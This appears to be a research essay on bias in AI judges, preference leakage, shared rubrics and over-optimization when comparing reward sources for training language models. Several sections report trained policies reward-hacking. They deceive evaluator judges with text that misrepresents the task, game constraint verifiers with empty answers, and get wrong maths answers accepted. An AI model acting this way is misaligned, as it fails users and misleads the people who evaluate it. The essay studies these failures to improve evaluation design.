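GPT-4o and LLaMA could get the near-zero scores in the last row by sharing the same tastes, so the scores don't show that either judge is neutral. In the notation above, quality cancels out of the disagreement between judges $i$ and $j$, leaving $k\,|t_i-t_j|^2$, which is zero whenever their tastes match. The table is what one would expect if GPT-4o and LLaMA had similar tastes and Gemini differed from both. In that case, replacing GPT-4o with LLaMA as the evaluator would do little to remove a bias toward GPT-4o's student over a human-trained policy, even though the two models come from different companies.

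Li and colleagues also had three annotators compare responses to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' judgments, Gemini's bias toward its own students was the largest, GPT-4o's was smaller and LLaMA's was the smallest.

They then varied the relationship between teacher and judge. To save money, they did this only for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the highest leakage for Mistral. Leakage averaged 13.3% over all three pairs, so the figures below are probably high.

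| Judge's link to the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the responses | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Taught the model that wrote them, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Taught the model that wrote them, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series as the writer | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
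| Labeled the pairs for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

In the two rows on inherited models, a Mistral model was first trained on the judge's responses and then generated the training data for a new Mistral student. The student was not trained on any of the judge's text, yet leakage was almost as high as when the judge generated the data. A model's family name is therefore a poor guide to whether it is independent of the judge, especially as developers seldom disclose whose outputs they trained on.

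The 2.8% leakage score for different series may be too low because the judges in that comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker. A weak judge decides more pairs at random, which pulls all its win rates toward 50% and lowers the leakage score even if its preferences are the same.

### Labels leak less than text

The 23.6% figure comes from students that imitated a teacher's writing, including its phrasing, layout and tone. When two arms differ only in their labels, neither reward source writes the responses, so a judge can pass on its preferences only by choosing between existing ones.

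Li and colleagues' DPO experiment is much closer to a comparison that swaps only the labels. They first fine-tuned the pretrained model on human-written data. GPT-4o and Gemini then each labeled pairs of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and DPO trained one policy on each set of labels. Average leakage fell to 5.2%, which is the better starting point for label-only comparisons. The 23.6% figure applies when the judge, or a model related to it, also writes the responses, as in Sharma and colleagues' runs that used GPT-4 as teacher, critic and evaluator.

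A leakage of 5.2% still means the two judges disagreed by about five points over which policy was better. In AlpacaFarm, human labels beat GPT-4 labels by the same margin, so a bias of this size can create or hide a reward-source effect of realistic size.

The estimate is also imprecise. A win rate over 805 questions has a standard error of nearly two points, so the 2.7% on AlpacaEval could easily be noise, though the 7.7% on Arena-Hard is less likely to be. The estimate comes from one pair of judges and one student model, and more training could move the policy further and increase the leakage. Both labelers were AI models. If people's preferences differ from GPT-4o's more than Gemini's do, a comparison of human and judge labels could be more biased.

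### How the preference travels

Judges can favor a related student without recognizing it. When Li and colleagues asked the three judges to identify their own students' responses, they did about as well as guessing, or worse. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up traces of their teachers.

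Some of those traces are superficial. The researchers had another model rewrite the responses to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. With a newer Gemini judge, leakage between the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. Leakage was lowest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher for writing and programming.

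*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) fits that pattern. Three models judged one another's answers, some of which contained false claims the experimenters had induced. Judges caught these claims in their own model's answers almost as often as other judges did (a difference of −0.5 points, 95% interval −2.7 to +1.7), but they raised fewer false alarms about their own model's sound answers.

Judges can also be biased against their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' scores for their own Arena-Hard answers with other judges' scores, and found biases from −38% to +90%. A researcher therefore can't correct for a related evaluator by subtracting a standard amount.

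Calibration against human labels can estimate how much a particular judge favors related models. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge human-labeled comparisons in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. Among the pairs where people preferred the other response, they calculated the share in which GPT-4 chose the related model's response, then subtracted the share of opposite mistakes. They call the difference error bias.

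| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge about the bias | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Correcting by one overall amount | 20.7 |
| Correcting by an amount estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

The last method, contextual calibration, worked best but left more than a third of the bias. It also needs a held-out set of similar comparisons to estimate the correction. Paraphrasing didn't help here, although rewriting had roughly halved leakage in the other experiment, so it isn't a dependable remedy. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends calibration by treating family bias as overconfidence about one group of answers and correcting many such groups at once.

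It is simpler to use different models for each role from the start. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this when they built a benchmark of preference pairs in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, using one set of models to generate the candidates and another to judge them. Two people then independently labeled 291 of the pairs as a check.

A related evaluator does little harm to a comparison if it is equally related to every arm. In *User as Code* (2026), a Gemini model judged seven systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked them in the same order on both benchmarks. But all seven systems used that same Gemini model to write their answers, so any bias toward Gemini's prose would have helped them all. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) trains with one Qwen judge and evaluates with a larger one from the same series, but its main comparisons change only how the training judge's scores are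 combined. But when an experiment compares human labels with judge labels, only the judge-label arm is related to the evaluator.

### When the prompt or rubric is the same

Unrelated models can also favor similar responses because researchers give them the same instructions. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on requests with checkable constraints, such as a required number of sentences. A verifier rewarded each satisfied constraint, and the researchers compared two kinds of bonus for also answering the request well. Their method, CALIF, gave the bonus when a response's probability, given the request without its constraints, fell within a range set by the original policy's answers. The alternative gave it when an AI judge rated the response above the judge's average rating.

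The judge used the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol later used to score the finished policies. Both were told to give a rating from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and adherence to the constraints.

| Bonus | Tulu 3 8B, quality | Tulu 3 8B, constraints met | Qwen3-4B, quality | Qwen3-4B, constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 5.23 | 29.8% | 4.95 | 43.3% |
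| Original policy as judge | 4.64 | 28.1% | 5.23 | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 5.43 | 26.9% | 5.32 | 41.0% |

The judge bonus beat CALIF on quality in three of four comparisons. CALIF beat both judges on all ten other metrics for Tulu and on seven of them for Qwen. Yoon and colleagues consider the judges' quality scores consistent with training that rewarded answers using the quality metric's own prompt. That is likely, but the judge bonus may also have improved answers in ways that the other benchmarks, which focus on detailed requirements, don't measure. Scoring the saved responses again with a differently worded prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Sharing the prompt didn't guarantee a higher score, since the Tulu policy that was judged by its original version during training scored lower than CALIF.

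A shared rubric can have a larger effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also tested strong evaluators without the rubric. Its panel had three judges, each from a different company. Strong judges preferred the trained policy when they scored with the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they scored without it. Training had improved completeness and scores on criteria for whether a response mentions something, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. Adding evaluators from more companies wouldn't have revealed this if they had all used the training rubric.

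Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the problem either. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) relies mainly on held-out questions scored through the same judge interface as the training questions. This tests whether the gains carry over to new questions, but not whether another evaluator would see them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats the training rubric's score as uninformative and has two judges from different model families rescore the answers without seeing the rubric.

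*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests scoring the same responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and tracking the gap between their scores. The paper treats a widening gap as a sign of reward hacking, on the grounds that a fixed bias would shift a judge's curve by a constant amount. But a fixed bias can also widen the gap if the policy moves toward the training judge's preferences during training. For example, if that judge favors numbered steps more than the stronger judge does, and the share of answers using them rises from 30% to 80%, the gap widens even though the policy has not exploited any error.

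### AI judges and people as groups

Evaluators with different makers and different prompts may still have tastes in common simply because they are all language models. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, provide a small test. They trained a 7B model with a reward that combined a Qwen judge's scores with programmatic checks. Four AI judges and three people then compared its responses with the original model's on 150 prompts, without knowing which was which. The majority verdicts were:

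| Evaluators | Trained policy wins | Tie | Original wins | Trained policy's share, ties excluded | Share with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 85.4% | 71.0% |

The AI judges chose the trained policy 12.7 percentage points more often than people did, but most of that gap comes from ties. Counting each tie as half a win reduces it to four points, and among pairs with a clear winner, people favored the trained policy slightly more than the AI judges did. The two groups also followed different procedures, since each AI judge saw every pair in both orders and each person saw it once. These results are at most weak evidence that AI judges as a group favor judge-trained policies. The Qwen evaluator's closer relationship made little difference. It chose the trained policy 62.0% of the time,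 against 56.7% to 60.0% for the other three, and with 150 prompts such differences are within the noise.

By the same reasoning, human evaluators should favor policies trained on human feedback, especially when the same people provide the feedback and evaluate the results. There is little direct evidence for this. In AlpacaFarm, the same crowdworkers did both, so shared tastes may explain some of the human-trained policy's lead. Measuring how much would require a separate group of people, with different guidelines, to judge the same responses.

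Even a separate group of evaluators would share some habits with the labelers. A hurried evaluator is as likely as a hurried labeler to pick the warm but wrong answer to the pens question, so a policy that became warmer but worse at arithmetic would be rewarded in training and then score well in evaluation.

Some human preferences, however, are part of quality rather than biases. If the intended users prefer a warm tone, an evaluator that ignores warmth fails to measure part of quality. Researchers need to decide whose preferences count before they can say which evaluator is biased.

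### Tests that share a verifier's blind spots

A program that checks outputs during training and another that checks them at test time can both leave the same qualities unmeasured. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations using only the verifier's reward for satisfied constraints, then tested them on IFBench, a separate benchmark that also checks constraints by program. The average share of prompts whose constraints were met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality rating given by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10 over the same training.

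One of their examples, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows that a response can pass while saying almost nothing. The model was asked for an explanation, with the constraint that it contain exactly five numbers. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. Three AI judges gave this response an average of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint. The size of such drops depends on the judges, but any reader can see that this response explains nothing.

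In a comparison of reward sources, this blind spot favors the verifier arm. A policy trained on human labels may have learned to answer the request, but IFBench gives no credit for that. Mathematics tests that check only the final number have a similar blind spot, since they don't penalize faulty reasoning or reward clear explanations.

### A crossed evaluation table

One way to detect these biases is to have each kind of evaluator score each policy. Suppose a study produces the following win rates against a fixed baseline:

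| Policy | Human evaluators | AI judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| Trained on judge labels | 56 | 64 | 60 |

The judge-trained policy is 12 points ahead when the judge evaluates, and the human-trained policy is 4 points ahead when people do. A study with only one kind of evaluator would have reported only one of these results.

Averaging the columns gives the judge-trained policy a lead of 4 points, but there is no good reason to trust that figure. Let $d$ be the judge-trained policy's true lead, $h$ the number of points by which human evaluators tilt toward the human-trained policy, and $j$ the judge's tilt toward its own. Then

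$$d - h = -4, \qquad d + j = 12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h + j = 16.$$

The table gives the sum of the two evaluators' biases, 16 points, but not the size of each. The human-trained policy is better by 4 if people are unbiased, and the judge-trained policy is better by 12 if the judge is. Averaging the two measured leads gives the true lead only if both biases are exactly 8. The range of −4 to 12 for the judge-trained policy's lead assumes that each evaluator favors the policy trained on its own kind of reward. If people and the judge both overrate long answers, and one policy writes longer ones, the true lead could fall outside that range.

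The average also depends on how many evaluators of each kind the researchers include. Three human panels and one judge would produce a tie, while one human panel and five similar judges would put the judge-trained policy ahead by 9.3 points. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between related models can't count as independent verification, so more judges don't necessarily add evidence.

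With 800 prompts per cell, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the human evaluators' 4-point preference is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, while the combined tilt of 16 points is more than four standard errors from zero. These results would be strong evidence that the evaluators disagree, but weak evidence about which policy people prefer.

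A third evaluation can help if it is independent of both reward sources. For instance, experts who labeled data for neither arm could check each response's claims against reliable references before choosing the better response. Suppose they put the judge-trained policy ahead by 2 points. If they are unbiased, then $d=2$, $h=6$ and $j=10$, so both original evaluators were biased, the judge more so. Another AI judge may not be independent enough, as the near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and LLaMA suggests.

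The new measure also has to cover the qualities in dispute. A count of factual errors can show that one policy is more accurate, but not which one users would rather read. If the policies tie on accuracy but people prefer one, the study should report both results instead of blending them into one score.

The comparison in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a crossed table. The researchers trained copies of a 4B model on medical questions, using the same rubrics but different AI judges. GPT-4o-mini, one of the training judges, scored the trained models' responses to 3,931 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model family, then scored the same responses.

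| Training judge | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |

Every score drops when GLM replaces GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, so GLM is the stricter grader, and a drop alone isn't a sign of bias. But the policies trained with GPT judges drop the most. The GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek policies are nearly tied under GPT-4o-mini, but the DeepSeek policy leads by 2.35 points under GLM. The policy trained with GPT-4o drops even more than the one trained with GPT-4o-mini, although the leakage results for models in the same series would suggest the reverse.

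Leniency shared by the training and evaluation judges may explain part of this. In other training runs, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model rate the same responses. When the two disagreed strongly, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating 99.61% of the time. In one such case, it gave nearly full marks to a response that contradicted an essential item in the rubric. A policy trained with a lenient judge is rewarded less for satisfying every item, and the same judge will miss the same omissions when it evaluates the policy.

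GLM could be biased toward the DeepSeek policy's responses, so its scores don't settle which policy is better. Liu and colleagues also tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions scored against an answer key rather than by a judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 40.0% and the one trained with DeepSeek scored 34.5%. But when they averaged over ten orderings of the answer choices, using a single trained copy of each policy, the scores were 38.4% and 38.0%. Those policies had trained on science questions, so the test can't resolve the disagreement over the medical policies. A more direct test would be to have doctors who played no part in writing the rubrics compare the saved HealthBench responses.

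## Unequal training pressure and the choice of checkpoint

Researchers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training and often report the score of just one, so even an unbiased evaluator sees the policy at only one point in its training. More training doesn't always improve that score. Every reward source makes some errors, and training a policy to earn reward tends to exploit them. At first the policy improves mostly in ways that users also value. Later, more of its gains come from the errors, and eventually its reward keeps rising while its outputs get worse. Training past that point is called over-optimization.

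Policies trained on different reward sources peak at different times. A comparison at step 200 may include one policy at its peak and another that is still improving, and the ranking could be reversed by step 1,000.

### Over-optimization curves

The standard description of this rise and fall comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people score a policy at dozens of points would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 response pairs with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized outputs against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

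They plotted the scores against the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big].$$

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is zero when the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$ behave identically. Lambert explains that developers estimate it by sampling text from the trained policy and comparing the probabilities that the two models give to that text. Gao and colleagues used the square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, because it gave simpler curves.

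The simplest curve is for best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy. The starting policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ means more pressure and a larger $d$. The true score, relative to the starting policy's, follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The coefficient $a$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $b$ determines how quickly errors reduce that gain. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike any the reward model was trained on. They found that $b$ was smaller for larger reward models. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ replacing the second $d$ in the formula.

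Suppose source A has $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.1$, and source B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.04$:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Score with source A | Score with source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| 3.3 | 11 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Source A leads until $d$ is about 3.3 and trails from then on. Its best policy scores 2.5 and source B's scores 4.0, but a researcher who stops at $d = 2$ will report that A is better. (Best-of-n sampling would need about 180,000 responses per prompt to reach the crossing, so in practice the problem mainly concerns reinforcement learning, which moves a policy much further.)

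Two policies trained for the same number of steps can move different distances. Gao and colleagues found that, without a drift penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If both policies in the example move 0.02 per step, B overtakes A at step 167. If B's policy moves half as fast, B overtakes A only at step 333, although neither curve has changed.

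Different reward sources are likely to train policies at different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives the starting policy's outputs nearly equal scores, however accurately it ranks them. A more accurate source can therefore look worse after the same number of training steps only because its policy has moved less.

The number of labels affects the curve too. In the theory behind *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows as

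$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of labeled comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further drift brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. An arm with 200,000 judge labels can therefore use about 3 nats more than an arm with 10,000 human labels, since $\log 20 \approx 3$. That figure is only a rough guide. The experiments supporting the theory selected or reweighted sampled responses and didn't train policies.

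Collecting fresh labels during training also moves the peak. Suppose an arm retrains its reward model $k$ times and covers a distance of $d/k$ in each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of refreshing the labels. A judge arm that labels new outputs every week has this advantage over a human arm whose labels were collected once, even if the judge labels no better than people do.

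There is some evidence that human and AI labels produce curves of different shapes. When Dubois and colleagues built their simulator of human feedback, labels from a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% against 66%), but training on those labels led to a qualitatively different pattern of over-optimization than training on human labels. To reproduce the human pattern, the team used 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Judge and human labels can therefore agree well on a fixed set of pairs and still differ in how much training they can support before over-optimization sets in.

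### Policies that rose by deceiving the judge

The most detailed evidence on training length comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale. It follows the design of Gao and colleagues but uses AI judges. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge to score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores.

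Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others, limited to 8 billion parameters, reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then learned to predict its scores through reinforcement learning. The non-reasoning judges learned only from the final scores.

Each judge supplied the reward for three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) that had already been trained as assistants. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, with no drift penalty in the main runs. At intervals, the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts that neither kind of training had used.

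By the end of training, most policies trained with non-reasoning judges scored close to the maximum of 9 with their own judges. Their scores from the reference judge rose to a peak and then fell sharply. Training with a larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but the scores still fell even with the 14B judge.

Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned near-maximum scores from their own judges, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. From these curves alone, the reasoning judges appear to solve over-optimization.

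The researchers then inspected 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text aimed at the evaluator, misrepresenting the task to make a useless response look like the right one. The reference judge already had instructions to mark down outputs designed to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed to stop the deception.

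The strategy also worked on another evaluator. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared this policy's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, where the opponent was o3-mini, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, also by deceiving the evaluator.

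The conclusion about the judges thus depends on when the comparison stops and who scores the outputs. At step 1,200, the reference judge favors the reasoning arms by a wide margin. Before the steep rise, their advantage would have been much smaller, or possibly absent. But a person reading the final Llama outputs would reject the policy outright.

### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Developers often choose a judge by its agreement with a trusted labeler on a fixed set of responses. In this study, that measure gave no warning of what happened in training. The agreement figures below are on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

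| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

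The judge with the highest agreement produced policies whose scores fell, and two judges with nearly identical agreement (86.0 and 85.9) produced opposite curves. This is probably because the agreement test used responses from ordinary models. It measures how a judge handles ordinary mistakes, but late in training the policies wrote text unlike anything in the test.

The table's comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning judges is also confounded. The successful reasoning judges reasoned before scoring, but they had also seen examples of the reference judge's reasoning, which the non-reasoning judges had not. Judges that learned to reason without those examples did no better than the non-reasoning judges, so reasoning alone can't account for the rise.

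By imitating the large reference judge's reasoning, the small training judge may have picked up its blind spots along with its standards. A policy that learned to fool the small judge would then fool the large one too, much as preference leakage can pass through a model that one judge has taught. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, and the researchers emphasize the benefits of more detailed supervision. But if the result depends on the training judge having copied the evaluator, it is weak evidence of how reasoning judges would do under a human evaluator.

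A different evaluator isn't necessarily independent, as seen in GPT-4.1's scores. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a similar problem with judges from different companies on grade-school mathematics. Qwen3 policies trained on their own verdicts raised their pass rate from 72% to 94% while their true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted many of the resulting errors, and 55% of the errors got through even when judges from all three families had to approve an answer.

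How often a policy's wrong answers fool a second judge seems to depend on which judge the policy learned to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on similar problems and had a Llama judge check the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges of different sizes. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but answers that had fooled larger ones fooled it more often. A second evaluator may therefore miss exploits that work against strong judges, even if it catches crude ones.

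### When the checkpoint decides the winner

Wang's experiment also compares AI judges with a verifier under one training recipe. A 1.5B model that initially solved 61% of 200 test problems trained for at least 150 steps on each reward source. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, while the verifier checked the final number. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

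| Reward source | Best checkpoint | Step of the best checkpoint | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | +3.7 | 40 | −18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | +3.0 | 70 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | +3.4 | 60 | 0 |
| Verifier | +5.5 | 120 | +4 |

At step 150, the policy trained with the verifier leads the one trained with the weakest judge by 22 points. If we compare each arm's best checkpoint instead, the lead is less than 2 points, which is within the noise for 200 problems and two to four runs per arm. The larger gap matters for a developer who would keep training without noticing the judge-trained policy's decline, and the smaller one for a developer who can recognize when to stop.

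Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide over-optimization. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on mathematics with a rule-based verifier, and the model averaged 55.0 over six benchmarks. They then added a small AI judge to reconsider answers that the verifier had rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge, the average rose to 57.3. Fine-tuning that judge made it more accurate on a fixed test, but the policy learned to exploit it, and the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment. The results table lists the best checkpoint from each run, so this run still scores 55.6. The table marks the run as hacked, but a reader who saw only the scores would rank it above the run with the rule-based verifier alone.

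The choice of step matters even when both policies are still improving. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two training algorithms, GRPO and GiGPO, on household tasks in a text-based game. GiGPO led by 23.4 points at step 150 but by only 13.5 at step 280. The lead shrank because GiGPO was already close to a perfect score and GRPO was catching up. A reward source that improves a policy faster would show the same shrinking lead over a slower one.

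### Choosing a checkpoint fairly

Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen policy is. With 200 test problems and an accuracy near 61%, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best of them would appear about 6 points better than it was. The best of five would appear about 4 points better, so an arm with more saved checkpoints has an unfair advantage. The inflation is smaller in practice because checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes. It can still exceed a realistic difference between reward sources.

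The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reusing the selection questions for the final score can overstate the gain. More validation data improved the choice, but the paper couldn't establish that the chosen checkpoints were better than the last ones. Its experiments used SFT, where the policy has no reward to exploit, so the last checkpoint is a riskier default in reward training. Still, reporting the last checkpoint's score next to the chosen one's takes little extra work and would have shown the declines in Wang's judge arms.

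The validation labels need to come from a source other than the reward sources being compared. In the Meta and Yale study, selecting the checkpoint that each arm's own training judge scored highest would have picked checkpoints near the end of training for the policies trained with non-reasoning judges, after those policies had declined. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this problem and proposes ranking checkpoints by their reward on the hardest training samples. That may reduce overfitting to easy questions, but it uses the same reward source, so it can't detect that source's consistent errors.

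A fair rule might be to train every arm for 1,000 steps, test it every 50 steps on 500 prompts labeled by experts who supplied no reward, keep the checkpoint with the highest score, and test that checkpoint once on new prompts. The researchers should write the rule down before training, because otherwise they can try several rules and keep the one that favors the result they expected.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, shows that it is practical to fix the training length and the smallest meaningful gap in advance. Zhang trained a small coding model in two arms with the same tasks, settings and five random seeds, changing only the test suite that supplied the reward. Before training, Zhang set the length at 400 steps and decided that a gap below 1.5 percentage points would count as negligible. The arm with the stricter tests finished 0.2 points ahead, with an upper bound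 of 0.75. The final tests were of the same kind as that arm's reward and should have favored it, which strengthens the evidence that the gap is negligible. The result holds for that length and model size, and a fixed length would be less informative if one arm's performance were already falling at step 400.

### Whole curves and matched KL

Plotting every arm's score throughout training avoids relying on a single checkpoint. The plots should use the same evaluator and the same way of generating outputs for every arm. In Wang's runs, the 1.5B policy trained with the 3B judge gained 23 points by step 50 when it sampled answers at random, but only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable next word. The policy had mostly learned to give the answers it already preferred more consistently. If one arm's curve used random sampling and the other's didn't, this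 effect alone could make one reward source look far better.

Results for each reward source need to be plotted twice, once against training steps and once against KL. The plot against steps shows what a given amount of training produces, though it ignores how long each source takes to score. The plot against KL compares policies at the same amount of drift, which removes differences that arise only because one policy moves faster. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two training algorithms in this second way, plotting final scores against KL for policies trained with different drift penalties. The two algorithms gave nearly the same curve.

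These plots are still needed when training includes a drift penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training earlier and didn't improve the score at a given KL, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The Meta and Yale researchers tried four penalty strengths with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and the policies exploited the judge at all four.

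Matched KL is also an imperfect measure of pressure, because KL measures how much the policy's probabilities change, regardless of whether the change matters. Suppose a policy chooses at random between two equally good synonyms at 20 places in a response. Learning to always pick the same ones produces a KL of $20 \log 2$, or about 14 nats, without affecting quality. Now suppose the starting policy produces a deceptive response once in 1,000 attempts. Learning to produce it every time produces a KL of only $\log 1{,}000$, or about 7 nats. At a matched KL of 7, the first policy would have fixed about half of its synonym choices, while the second would be deceptive in every response.

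KL alone doesn't establish whether a policy is hacking its reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation of why a policy can earn high reward but perform poorly in practice at only moderate KL. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports good policies at large KL when the reward model was trained not to overestimate unfamiliar responses.

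No single KL is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that KL values associated with severe over-optimization in a 2.8B model caused no immediate collapse in 1B and 6.9B models. Wang defined the onset of hacking as the point where the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. A 0.5B policy with a 3B judge reached that point at 5 to 7 nats, and a 1.5B policy with a 7B judge reached it at about 14 to 16. At 10 nats, the smaller pair would be well into over-optimization, while the larger pair would not have reached it.

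Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. KL can also be misleading within one method if the reward sources encourage different response lengths. A response's KL is summed over its words, so a policy that writes long solutions can have a large total KL from small changes at each word. Reporting KL per word alongside the total would reveal this.

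Researchers can't match arms on training reward when the reward source differs between them, because a verifier's pass rate, a judge's score out of 9 and a human-trained reward model's output have no common scale. Measuring training pressure by reward did make reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look more alike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but those used the same kind of reward model throughout.

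### Reading the outputs

The researchers discovered what the Llama policy was doing by reading its outputs, because neither the curves nor the KL values showed it. If a strategy appears in 3% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. Even a small team can read 100 outputs at several checkpoints from each arm, and readers who don't know which arm produced an output are less likely to excuse the arm they favor.

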